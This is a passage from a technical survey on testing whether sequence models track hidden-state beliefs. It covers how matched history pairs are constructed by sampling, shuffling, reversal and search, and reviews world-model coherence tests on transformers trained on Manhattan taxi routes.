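| Counts and the last k symbols | It keeps frequencies and a short memory | It keeps a leaky count or a longer memory |
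| Probabilities for the next observation | It keeps only its next prediction | It keeps some other summary of the past |
| Best action | It keeps only its next choice | It keeps the value of each action |
| Value of every action | It keeps only what matters for reward | It keeps visible details unrelated to reward |

Counts and recent symbols are statistics of the visible history. When no single set of these statistics is the natural choice, Garg recommends a series of baselines, each containing the one before. For matched pairs, this means reporting whether the difference remains as statistics are added to the declared set.

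The other three rows match histories on quantities that an ideal predictor or agent would calculate from the belief. A match on the next observation requires that different beliefs can give the same prediction. In the running example they cannot, because the probability of *a* determines P(L). With three hidden states and two symbols they can, because a belief has two free numbers and a prediction has only one.

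Two histories that share a best action are only weakly matched, because the agent's beliefs after them can differ. In the Tiger problem, it is best to listen both at the start and after one sound from the left, although the belief that the tiger is on the left has risen from 0.5 to 0.85. Requiring every action to have the same value after both histories is stricter. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares three requirements on an agent's encoding of its history. A belief-like encoding is enough to predict the next observation and the reward, and the agent can update it from the previous encoding. A self-predictive encoding is enough to predict the reward and the next encoding. A value-preserving encoding gives two histories the same code only if every action has the same optimal value after both. The paper shows that every belief-like encoding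 is self-predictive and every self-predictive encoding is value-preserving, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Histories with equal values can imply different beliefs. Suppose the dealer in Three Card Monte first shows an ace, a king and a queen, and pays only for finding the ace. Two games start with the ace in the same place but the king and queen switched, and the dealer makes the same swaps in both. Every choice then has the same value in both games, but the beliefs about the full arrangement differ. An agent that represents this difference keeps more information than it needs to earn the reward. An agent that ignores it may still track the ace perfectly, so a negative result on this pair is weak evidence against belief tracking.

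The rows cannot be put in a single order from weakest to strongest match. Two histories with equal action values may have different counts, so a difference between them could come from the counts. The strongest pairs match both visible statistics and predicted quantities.

### A pair with the same next prediction

The zero-one-random process of Shai and colleagues provides such a pair. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit the random bit". An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over these states, in that order.

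Suppose the first symbol is 1. The fixed 1 has probability 1/3, and a random bit that comes out as 1 has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the random bit is next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 is next. Now suppose a 0 follows. A random bit that comes out as 0 has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the fixed 0 also has probability 1/3. The next symbol is therefore equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the belief after 10 is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

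The history 01 determines the hidden state. The 1 can't be a random bit, because a random bit always follows the fixed 1, and this 1 follows a 0. It must therefore be the fixed 1, so the belief is (0, 0, 1).

| | After 10 | After 01 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Probability that the next bit is 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the bit after next is 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Prediction if the next bit is 0 | 1 for certain | 0 for certain |
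| Prediction if the next bit is 1 | even odds | 0 for certain |

The two histories have the same length, the same counts and the same next prediction. They are equally probable, at 1/3 each, and their last symbols were equally surprising, with probability 2/3 each. They end in different symbols, so memory of the last symbol could still explain why a model distinguishes them. A good predictor has to distinguish them because their predictions differ after one more bit, as the last two rows of the table show.

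No other pair of equal-length histories in this process has different beliefs but the same next prediction, because any three bits reveal the hidden state exactly. One pair is not enough to show that a model's internal differences follow differences in belief, so experiments on next-symbol matches need processes with more beliefs.

### Same-belief pairs

The complementary test uses a same-belief pair: two histories that have different summary statistics but imply the same belief. In the zero-one-random process, 01 and 1101 differ in length and in their counts, but both imply the belief (0, 0, 1). The second history starts with two 1's, which can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random bit. The remaining 01 must then be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so the next bit is random, as it is after 01 alone.

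The difference in length is a drawback with transformers, because their activations depend on position. The histories 1101 and 1001 avoid this problem because both have four bits. Both lead to (0, 0, 1), and they differ only in the random bit, which carries no information about what follows. In the running example, an experimenter can use histories that nearly match, such as *aaab* and *baba*, which give P(L) of 0.611 and 0.629 despite their different counts of *a* and *b*.

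Using both kinds of pair distinguishes explanations that one kind alone could not. If a model's relevant state depends only on the declared statistics, it should be the same across a matched pair but may differ across a same-belief pair. If it depends only on the belief, it should be the same across a same-belief pair but may differ across a matched pair. A network that simply encodes every token, as a random one does, has different states across both kinds of pair. A model that tracks the belief can also store other information about the text, so its state may differ somewhat across a same-belief pair, but the part of its activity that represents the belief should be nearly equal.

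### Related methods

Linguists use minimal pairs to test a model's knowledge of grammar. The benchmark *BLiMP* (2019) has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each set built around one grammatical contrast, such as "that chair" against "those chair". According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), the two sentences differ in one structural or lexical property, and a model scores a point when it identifies the acceptable one. The design must control for length and word frequency, much as a matched pair controls for its declared statistics. But neither history in a matched pair is wrong, and the two may look very different. They must differ in the belief, which is not visible in the text.

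Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) by adjusting random noise until a network's activations at a chosen stage nearly matched those for a natural image or sound. People often could not recognise the results when the chosen stage was late in the network. A matched pair is instead chosen to have equal statistics, and its activations may or may not differ. The two methods could be combined by searching for two histories with nearly equal activations at every layer but very different futures. Finding such a pair would be evidence against belief tracking.

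A more similar method is maximum differentiation competition, which *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes as a way to compare two models of perception. The experimenter changes a stimulus so that one model's response rises or falls while the other's stays fixed, then swaps the models' roles. If the summary statistics and the belief replace the two responses, changing the belief while holding the statistics fixed produces matched pairs, and the reverse produces same-belief pairs.

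Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared networks without holding anything fixed. They created images that one network classified as, say, a 7 and another as a 3, then asked people what they saw. People's answers had to contradict at least one network. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applies the idea to pairs of sentences that two language models rank in opposite orders. This approach works only when the rival hypotheses make definite predictions. The leaky count does, so the single history *aaaab* can test it against the exact belief. The general statistic-only hypothesis lets g be any function, so it predicts only that two histories with equal statistics will have the same effect. Testing that takes a pair of histories.

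Matched pairs also differ from counterfactuals as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines them. Such a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if one variable had been different and the background conditions had stayed the same. A matched pair consists of two histories that the process could produce, and nobody sets the hidden state in either. The histories differ in the evidence they provide about the hidden state, but the hidden state itself may be the same in both. If the process generated the two histories of the running pair independently, their final hidden states would agree about 48% of the time.

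## How to construct matched pairs

The methods below use three functions that take any history and return, respectively, its declared statistics, the belief, and its probability. The simplest method generates many histories and looks for pairs among them.

### Sampling and sorting

1. Generate many histories of the same length from the process.
2. Compute the statistics and the belief for each history.
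3. Put histories with equal statistics into the same group.
4. In each group, pair the two histories whose beliefs are farthest apart.

A convenient distance between two beliefs is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each hidden state. With two hidden states, this is the absolute difference in P(L).

In the running example, suppose the declared statistics are length, first symbol and two-symbol counts, which together also determine the last symbol. The group that contains *aaaabbba* then has four members.

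| History | P(L) | Probability of the history |
|---|---|---|
| *aaaabbba* | 0.473 | 0.0038 |
| *aaabbbaa* | 0.784 | 0.0026 |
| *aabbbaaa* | 0.912 | 0.0026 |
| *abbbaaaa* | 0.950 | 0.0038 |

The method picks the top and bottom rows, which are the running pair. If there are few possible histories, a program can list them all instead of sampling. Mess3, the three-symbol process that Farrugia-Roberts used, has only 59,049 possible sequences of ten symbols.

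The listing below adds a minimum belief gap, a limit on how much the two probabilities may differ, and an assignment to training or test data.

```
groups = {}                        # statistics -> {history: times drawn}
repeat N times:
    h = sample_history()
    groups[s(h)][h] += 1

pairs = []
matched_draws = 0
for key, members in groups:
    ok = all pairs (x, y) of different members where
             distance(b(x), b(y)) >= min_gap
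         and |log_p(x) - log_p(y)| <= max_log_ratio
    matched_draws += total draws of the histories that appear in ok
    if ok is not empty:
        x, y = the pair in ok with the largest distance
        split = "test" if hash(key) % 5 == 0 else "train"
        add (x, y, split) to pairs

report pairs, their gaps, and matched_draws / N
```

A process with no matched pairs is a good test of the code. In Chedid's example of an unchanging source, all histories with the same difference between the two counts imply the same belief. If the declared statistics are the counts, any pair the program returns indicates a bug.

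The same program can find same-belief pairs by grouping histories by belief and pairing those within a group that have different statistics. These pairs show how much a model's internal state varies for reasons unrelated to the belief, which can be a large amount. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examined a transformer trained on strings of brackets, which are naturally summarized by the number of brackets still open. That number explained at most 42% of the variance in the model's hidden states, while the full sequence explained about 97%.

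### Shuffling with fixed counts

Sampling works poorly when histories are long or the statistics are detailed, because few random histories match on every statistic. Shuffling instead starts from one history and constructs others that match it.

Biologists developed the method for a similar purpose. The stability of a folded RNA molecule depends on which letters are neighbours, so a fair comparison needs random sequences with the same two-letter counts. Jiang, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *uShuffle*, describe a program that shuffles a sequence while preserving the counts of all blocks of k symbols. For k = 2 it works as follows:

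1. Draw a point for each distinct symbol and an arrow for each step from one symbol to the next. The history *aaaabbba* gives three arrows from *a* to *a*, one from *a* to *b*, two from *b* to *b* and one from *b* to *a*. The history is a path that uses every arrow once.
2. For every point except the one where the path ends, choose which outgoing arrow to use last. From every point, following these last arrows must lead to the end point. Here the last arrow out of *b* has to be the one to *a*.
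3. Put the other arrows out of each point in random order.
4. Start at the first symbol, and at each point follow the next unused arrow on its list.

In this example, the only choice that affects the result is when to use the arrow from *a* to *b*. Using it first gives *abbbaaaa*, and using it after the three arrows from *a* to *a* gives *aaaabbba*. The four possible positions produce the four histories in the table above, with equal probability.

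For larger k, the points are blocks of k − 1 symbols. A shuffle keeps the path's first and last points, so it also preserves the first and last k − 1 symbols and the counts of all shorter blocks. But a larger k leaves fewer possible partners. With k = 3, for example, *aaaabbba* has only one path, so every shuffle returns the original.

The hard part is choosing the last arrows so that every shuffle is equally likely. According to Jiang and colleagues, Altschul and Erickson published the first algorithm that did so in 1985, but it chose the last arrows by trial and error. uShuffle uses a faster method by Wilson. It takes a random walk from each point not yet connected to the end point until the walk reaches a connected point, and erases any loops. On a desktop computer, uShuffle made 12,000 shuffles of each of 69 short RNA sequences in one second.

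The program produces each of these shuffles with equal probability, but the process may generate some more often than others. In the table, the probabilities differ by a factor of about 1.4, and a process with strict rules may make some shuffles impossible. An experimenter should therefore compute the belief and the probability of each shuffle before choosing a pair.

### Reversal

In some processes, writing a history backwards gives a partner with the same probability. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues, 2011) calls a process reversible if every sequence is as probable as its reversal. The running example is reversible.

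Reversing a history always preserves the count of each symbol. It preserves the count of each two-symbol block only if every block occurs as often as its reversal. If the alphabet has only two symbols, this happens whenever the history begins and ends with the same symbol.

Detailed balance is a quick check for reversibility. For every symbol x and every two states i and j, the probability of being in i and moving to j while emitting x must equal the probability of being in j and moving to i while emitting x. Any HMM that passes is reversible, but Ellison and colleagues note that some reversible HMMs fail. The running example is reversible but fails because the probability of being in L and moving to R while emitting *a* is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, while the probability of being in R and moving to L while emitting *a* is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04.

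If an HMM fails the quick check, a full test of reversibility is to compare the probability of every sequence shorter than twice the number of hidden states with that of its reversal. The running example has two hidden states, so the test covers sequences of up to three symbols. The only ones that change when reversed are *ab* and *ba*, with probability 0.178 each, and *aab*, *baa*, *abb* and *bba*, with probability 0.096 each. Every sequence is as likely as its reversal, so the process is reversible.

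Checking only short strings can make an irreversible process look reversible. In the zero-one-random process, every string of up to three bits is as probable as its reversal, but 0010 has probability 1/12 and 0100 has probability 1/6, so reversing either one would give an unbalanced pair. Reversal is worth trying, but it often fails because most processes are irreversible, according to a survey by Ellison and colleagues.

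### Reordering moves and exchanging roles

In a game with fixed rules and nothing concealed, the moves determine the position, so the belief puts all its probability on one position. The position is still hidden from a model that sees only a list of moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represent such settings as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. They sample move sequences that lead to the same state or to different states, and the rules determine which sequences are valid.

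Their pairs do not have to agree on any summary of the moves. To require that they agree on the counts of each player's moves, an experimenter can take one legal game, reorder each player's moves and replay the result from the start, discarding the new order if any move is illegal. If the final position differs from that of the original game, the two games are a matched pair for those counts. If it is the same, they are a same-belief pair.

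In some games, reordering the moves cannot produce a matched pair with different states. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 in which play continues until the board is full, and they define the state as the number of discs in each column. Every legal reordering of the same moves therefore leads to the same state. Othello is more suitable because the order of the moves affects which discs change colour.

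For records of an agent's work, swapping roles can be more natural than changing the order. *Active Neural Matter* (Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a program with two pending requests. In the first history, recipient A is waiting for sensor 1 and recipient B for sensor 2. In the second, the sensors are swapped. A summary that records only "two requests pending, no replies" is the same for both. But if sensor 1 then returns 2 and sensor 2 returns 7, the program reports 2 to A after the first history and 7 after the second.

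### Searching for the largest gap

Random shuffles may miss the pair with the largest belief gap. A beam search looks for it by building histories one symbol at a time and keeping only the most promising ones:

1. Start with the empty history.
2. Extend every stored history by every possible next symbol, and update its statistics, belief and probability.
3. Discard histories whose probability is below a chosen minimum for their length.
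4. Group the rest by their statistics. In each group, keep the few with the highest P(L) and the few with the lowest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the histories are long enough, then pair the highest with the lowest in each group.

The program must be able to compute the new statistics from the old ones and the next symbol. For two-symbol counts, this means storing the last symbol too.

In the running example, if there is no minimum probability, keeping one history with the highest P(L) and one with the lowest in each group is enough to find the largest gap. Both update rules are increasing, so if one history has a higher P(L) than another, it still does after both receive the same next symbol. Replacing the beginning of a history with the highest member of its group therefore can't lower the final belief. At length 40 there are 1,562 groups, so the program stores at most 3,124 histories out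 of about a trillion. At length 8 the search finds *aaabbbba* and *abbbbaaa*, with P(L) of 0.398 and 0.898, a slightly larger gap than in the running pair.

Requiring a minimum probability removes this guarantee, because the search may keep an extreme history whose extensions are all too rare. With three or more hidden states, beliefs have no single order from low to high, so the search has to keep histories that are extreme in several directions, and it may miss the best pair.

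The search applies to histories the maximum differentiation method that Wang and Simoncelli, in *Maximum Differentiation (MAD) Competition*, describe for models of perception.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* uses a local search that can be adapted to long histories. The search replaces one word of a sentence at a time to lower the sentence's probability under one language model, without letting its probability under another fall below the original sentence's. It stops after eight unsuccessful attempts in a row. For matched pairs, each step could exchange two segments that have the same k − 1 symbols on either side. Jiang and colleagues note that this exchange preserves k-symbol counts. The search would keep an exchange if it widened the belief gap and left the probability acceptable.

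Searching produces more informative pairs than sampling, but less natural ones. In the same sentence study, randomly chosen pairs showed no significant differences among nine language models, while pairs selected from a corpus because two models disagreed about them showed many. Rewritten sentences separated the models even further. But people consistently preferred the original sentences, even when the best models assigned the rewritten ones an equal or higher probability.

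### Exact beliefs

All these methods require the correct belief. If the process is a known HMM with a manageable number of states, the update rule gives this belief exactly.

The rule depends on the parameters of the process, which may vary between sequences. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* generates a new five-state HMM for every sequence and encodes its parameters in a header at the start. Two histories with equal symbol counts but different headers could imply different beliefs because the processes differ, so both histories in a matched pair from this setup should have the same header.

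When an agent acts, the update also depends on the action. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives an example in which one action keeps a hidden bit unchanged and another sets it at random. The agent then sees the bit through a sensor that is wrong with probability η. If p is the current probability that the bit is 1, the probability of seeing a 1 is η + p(1 − 2η) after the holding action and 1/2 after the random one. A difference in p therefore changes the prediction for the next observation only if the agent holds the bit, so testing a matched pair with the random action will not reveal the difference.

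The update also assumes that the agent chose its actions from the visible history alone. If the actions came from an expert who could see the hidden state, they are themselves evidence about that state, and the calculation must include that evidence.

### Approximate beliefs from simulators

Exact calculation is often impossible in a complex simulator. One can instead run the simulator many times and keep the runs that reproduce the history exactly. The hidden states of those runs are samples from the belief, but the number of runs needed rises quickly with the length of the history. In the running example, about one run in 270 reproduces *aaaabbba*. For a typical history of 40 symbols, about one in 90 billion does.

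A particle filter avoids this by keeping a large set of possible hidden states, called particles. At each step it moves every particle according to the simulator's rules, weights it by the probability of the actual observation in that state, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. The share of particles in each state estimates the belief. The method needs a formula for the probability of an observation in a given state, which some simulators do not provide.

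Errors in these estimates also bias the choice of pairs. A program that selects for the largest estimated gap will tend to pick pairs whose errors push the two beliefs apart, so the true gaps will usually be smaller than estimated. Estimating the beliefs again with new particles after choosing the pairs removes this bias.

Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, studies how to choose among several approximate methods when the simulator can only generate samples. A simulated run provides both a history and the hidden state at its end, and that state is an exact random draw from the true belief for that history. One draw reveals little about one history, but draws from many histories can show which method is best. To compare two methods, the procedure is:

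1. For each simulated history, draw many hidden states from each method's belief.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of draws apart.
3. Apply the classifier to the true hidden state and to one new draw from each method.
4. Average the classifier's outputs over all histories, and choose the method whose average is closer to the average for the true states.

With more than two methods, the procedure compares every pair and picks the method whose largest discrepancy is smallest. The classifiers take only hidden states as input, so they don't have to be designed to read whole histories. Jiang proves that, with enough samples, the selected method's average error falls below any given limit if one of the methods is exactly right and the classifiers have at least some ability to distinguish wrong methods from it.

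Comparing the methods by how well they predict the next observation requires no access to true hidden states and ignores hidden details that never affect what anyone sees, but it can miss a badly wrong belief. In the zero-one-random process, the correct belief after 10 is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and a method that returned (0, 0, 1) would predict the next bit equally well. Jiang gives a general example in which a method is wrong only at a step where the observation carries no information about the state. A test on the next observation can't detect the error, but simulating several steps forward from the wrong hidden states gives wrong predictions.

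An experimenter also has to check that the two histories in a matched pair lead to different futures. One way is to draw hidden states from the approximate belief, simulate onward from each and count how often some event occurs. If the belief is within 0.05 of the truth, in the distance defined earlier, the estimated probability of any future event is also within 0.05, apart from sampling noise. This guarantee no longer holds if the experimenter draws a new hidden state at every step, because the errors can accumulate.

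The proof covers the average error over histories from the policy that generated the data, but the error on matched pairs may be higher. If the average error is 0.01 and the histories chosen for the pairs make up 2% of all runs, their average error could be as high as 0.5. Using a different policy can also increase the average error. If the new policy is twice as likely as the original to take each of ten actions in a history, that history becomes 1,024 times as common, and its error has 1,024 times the weight in the average.

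A direct check is to generate new runs and keep those whose histories belong to the chosen pairs. For the high-belief and low-belief members separately, the share of runs that end in L should match the average P(L) that the method reports. This checks the average gap between the two groups on the histories that the experiment uses.

### A hidden variable planted in text

Nobody knows the full process that generates ordinary text, so nobody can compute the true belief about its hidden state. Jerpelea therefore planted the eight-valued hidden variable described earlier. As a language model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote text, a program added one of eight fixed vectors to its activations at each token. The hidden variable was the choice of vector. From one token to the next, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

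To update the belief, the program runs the writing model with each of the eight vectors and records the probability of the token that came next. It then uses these eight probabilities as the emission probabilities in the usual update rule.

This works only if the next token depends on the visible text and the current vector alone. Language models normally store the results of earlier computations and reuse them, so vectors from earlier steps would still affect later tokens. Computing the exact belief would then require considering every possible sequence of past vectors, and the number of sequences triples with each token because the variable can stay the same or move to either neighbour. Jerpelea avoided this by recomputing the stored results from the text at every step, without any added vector.

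Shuffling such text would destroy its grammar, so it is more practical to find pairs by sampling and sorting. The statistics have to be fairly coarse, such as the frequencies of a few common words, or few passages will match. Each token carries only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the variable (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so passages usually have to be long to produce a large belief gap.

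### Probability and typical histories

If one member of a pair is much rarer than the other, a difference in the model's response could come from its greater familiarity with the more common one. Reversal avoids this problem in reversible processes. With other methods, an experimenter can limit the ratio of the two probabilities, as the listing does, and check that the high-belief member is the rarer one in about half of the pairs. The experimenter can also check that the high-belief member has the more surprising final symbol in about half of the pairs.

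Both histories in a pair should also resemble the model's training data. Golan and colleagues let their artificial images leave the training distribution because they wanted to expose how each network generalized to unfamiliar inputs. A test of belief tracking is meant to show how the model handles normal histories, and a strange response to a strange history is weak evidence of that.

The search needs an upper limit on probability as well as a minimum, to exclude histories that are unusual because they are too predictable. Over 40 symbols, the search in the running example favours histories made of a few long runs, such as nineteen *a*'s, twenty *b*'s and one *a*. The total surprise of that history (minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability) is about 23 bits, while the average for histories of this length is about 36. It is far more probable than most individual histories, yet the process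 rarely produces anything so regular.

Selecting pairs from different probability levels also helps. In the sentence study, the final selection for each pair of models included one original sentence per model from each tenth of the probability range.

### Keeping pairs together in the data

Both members of a pair should be on the same side of the train-test split for any probe or baseline. Suppose a baseline's only input is the declared statistics. If it trains on *aaaabbba*, it learns to predict 0.473 for those statistics, and on *abbbaaaa* it is wrong by 0.477. A baseline that had learned the average of the two beliefs would be wrong by only 0.238. Separating the pair therefore makes the baseline look worse than it is, and belief tracking look better by comparison.

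One history can belong to several possible pairs, so the listing assigns whole groups of histories to the training or test set. Histories from different points in the same run share their early symbols, so they should stay together too. Using a separate run for each history is simpler.

### Gaps, coverage and rare histories

A report of the results should include the distribution of belief gaps, not only the largest, and the share of histories that have a partner. That share depends heavily on whether it counts possible histories equally or weights them by probability. Of the 256 possible histories of eight symbols in the running example, 236 match at least one other on the first symbol and two-symbol counts. The 20 without a partner make up 8% of the possible histories but 26% of those the process generates. They include the two histories with no change of symbol and the 14 with only one.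 Requiring a minimum belief gap would leave more histories without a partner.

A result from matched pairs applies most directly to the histories that have partners. A model might use a simple rule for the common histories with long runs and something closer to the full belief for the others, or the reverse. A model may fail on rare pairs because it does not track beliefs, or because it tracks them well only on the kinds of history that were common in training.

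Choosing the most extreme pair in each group adds to the problem. In the group of four histories above, the chosen pair has a belief gap of 0.48, but drawing two different members in proportion to their probabilities gives an average gap of 0.28. Extreme pairs are better for detecting whether a model responds to the belief at all, while randomly drawn pairs give a better estimate of how much that response matters on ordinary data.

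## Testing the model's continuations

An experimenter can test a pair of histories using only the model's outputs, without access to its activations. The experimenter gives the model each history and compares the probabilities it assigns to continuations several tokens long. The probability of a continuation is the product of the model's next-token probabilities along it.

Comparing only next-step predictions may not be enough to tell two histories apart. In the zero-one-random process, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both 10 and 01, and the predictions differ only when they include the bit after that. Vafa and colleagues based a test on longer continuations for settings in which the history determines the state exactly, such as board games and street maps.

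### Valid continuations

In these settings, a deterministic finite automaton, meaning a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, determines which sequences are valid. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, the smallest automaton for a set of sequences has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories, so for any two of its states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other. Causal states group histories similarly, but by the probability of each future instead of whether it is possible.

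A model recovers the automaton if it gives positive probability to the valid sequences and to no others. Vafa and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if the model allows exactly the valid next tokens after every valid history. However, a model can come close to meeting this condition without coming close to recovering the automaton. In the version of Connect-4 described earlier, which has seven columns, a move is invalid only if the column is full. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the history, carries no information about the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, no column is full on (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3%, of the possible boards, and the model's next move is certain to be valid on all of these.

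Vafa and colleagues define two sets of continuations to find what such a test misses. The interior of two states contains the sequences that are valid from both. The boundary contains the sequences that are valid from the first state but become invalid from the second only at the last move. Suppose two boards differ only in one column, which has room for four more discs on the first board and three on the second. Playing that column four times is in the boundary, and playing it three times is in the interior. In one of the paper's examples, the boundary sequences have between 4 and 30 moves, and the interior contains about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves. A test that samples continuations at random can therefore easily miss the difference between two boards.

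### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues compare the true boundary with the one that the model's probabilities imply. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

The compression test uses same-belief pairs, which are pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary for each pair is empty, so any continuation that the model accepts after one history but not the other is an error. The experimenter samples 30 continuations from the model after the first history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. A pair scores 0 if the model rejects any of them and 1 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score across pairs.

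The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states and scores the model on recall and precision. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of continuations in the model's own boundary that are valid after the first history and invalid after the second. The Connect-4 model that gives every move equal probability has a distinction recall of 0 but perfect compression, because its predictions are the same after every history.

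### The Manhattan taxi models

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. Each sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a series of compass directions and an end marker. The first dataset contains the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For the second, they added random delays to the streets before finding the shortest routes. The third consists of random walks. The model trained on the first dataset had 89 million parameters, and the models trained on the other two had 1.5 billion each.

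| Training routes | Training data | Next move valid | Probe accuracy for intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million routes, 120 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million routes, 1.7 billion tokens | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million routes, 4.7 billion tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

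The next-move scores round to 1.00, and 97% of the routes generated by the shortest-paths model were the true shortest ones. Yet all three models often accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only where a route made an invalid move. The map had flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

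When detours (randomly chosen legal turns) replaced 1% of the shortest-paths model's moves, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, the share fell to 8%. The noisy-paths model's share fell to 52% and 3% at the same two rates. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its moves replaced, and 74% of the time with three-quarters replaced. When those three-quarters were replaced with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, instead of a random one, it produced valid routes 51% of the time.

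The results for the two shortest-path datasets are hard to interpret as evidence about state tracking. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would have low distinction recall, because it would give almost no probability to legal turns that no shortest route takes. The test histories are random walks, which are rarely shortest routes, so these models were also tested on inputs unlike their training data.

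The comparison is fairer for the random-walk model. Given the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far, the earlier route carries no information about the rest of a random walk. The two routes in a compression pair have equal lengths, so a correct predictor would give every continuation the same probability after both. But this model's high distinction scores are weak evidence against the statistic-only hypothesis. On a regular grid, the origin and the number of moves in each direction determine the location, so a model could separate most pairs by counting moves. Pairs matched on these counts would have to come from places with irregular streets.

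### The acceptance threshold

The main objection to these scores is that the threshold counts small differences in probability as failures. If a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other, the pair fails at ε = 0.01. Each pair also has many chances to fail because it is tested on 30 samples. If each sample had 40 tokens, and each token had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a mismatch, about 45% of pairs would fail.

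The random-walk model's scores at other thresholds show how much the choice matters:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A very low threshold makes the model accept almost every continuation, which raises compression but ruins recall. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models are incoherent at every threshold. This is convincing for the two models trained on shortest paths, whose distinction recall never exceeds 0.34. But the random-walk model does much better at a threshold of 0.0001 than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. It also does much better if the test accepts the most probable tokens until their probabilities total 99.9%, which gives a compression precision of 0.73 with perfect distinction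 scores.

### Losing track during the continuation

A long continuation tests both the model's state at the end of the two histories and whether the model keeps updating that state correctly. With single-move continuations, the random-walk model's compression precision was 100%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations to find out where the failures arise. They identified the current intersection by comparing the activations with the average activations for each intersection. This method identified the correct shared intersection for both routes in all 146 compression pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The model made more illegal moves as the distance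 increased, but the activations at the end of the routes still matched the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases.

Their explanation is that the model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of the residual stream. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model makes a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one. This is most likely at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the states in the rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated to reproduce the map test. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691.

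These results count against the claim that the random-walk model has no coherent map, but the compression failures are still meaningful. The model estimates its location partly from activations at earlier positions, which differ between two routes to the same intersection, so the route can still have some influence even when both give the same current location. The activations of the models trained on shortest paths are consistent with their poor behavioural scores. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-paths model and 17% in the noisy-paths model, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model.

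Changing the training objective helps somewhat. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on the random walks while a small network learned to predict each final-layer vector from the previous vector and the next token. The resulting model scored 0.71 on compression, compared with 0.65 for ordinary next-token training. In the detour test, with three-quarters of its moves replaced at random, it produced valid routes 95% of the time, compared with 85% for next-token training. A model trained to predict several future tokens also reached 95% on detours, but only 0.64 on compression. All of these models trained for six passes through the data instead of one, and the test used destinations no more than 50 moves away, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they measured models of the same shape under their own procedure.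 The model trained with the extra network scored 0.556 on compression and 78.5% on detours, compared with 0.523 and 77.5% for next-token training.

### Language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. A prompt gives statements such as "Person A is in seat 1", and the state is the set of arrangements that fit them. This is closer to a belief than a taxi's location is, because several arrangements may remain possible. To test compression, they gave each model two sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible, then asked after each set whether five further statements could be true. If the model's answers differed on any of the five, it counted as a failure.

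| Model | Accuracy on fully specified puzzles | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
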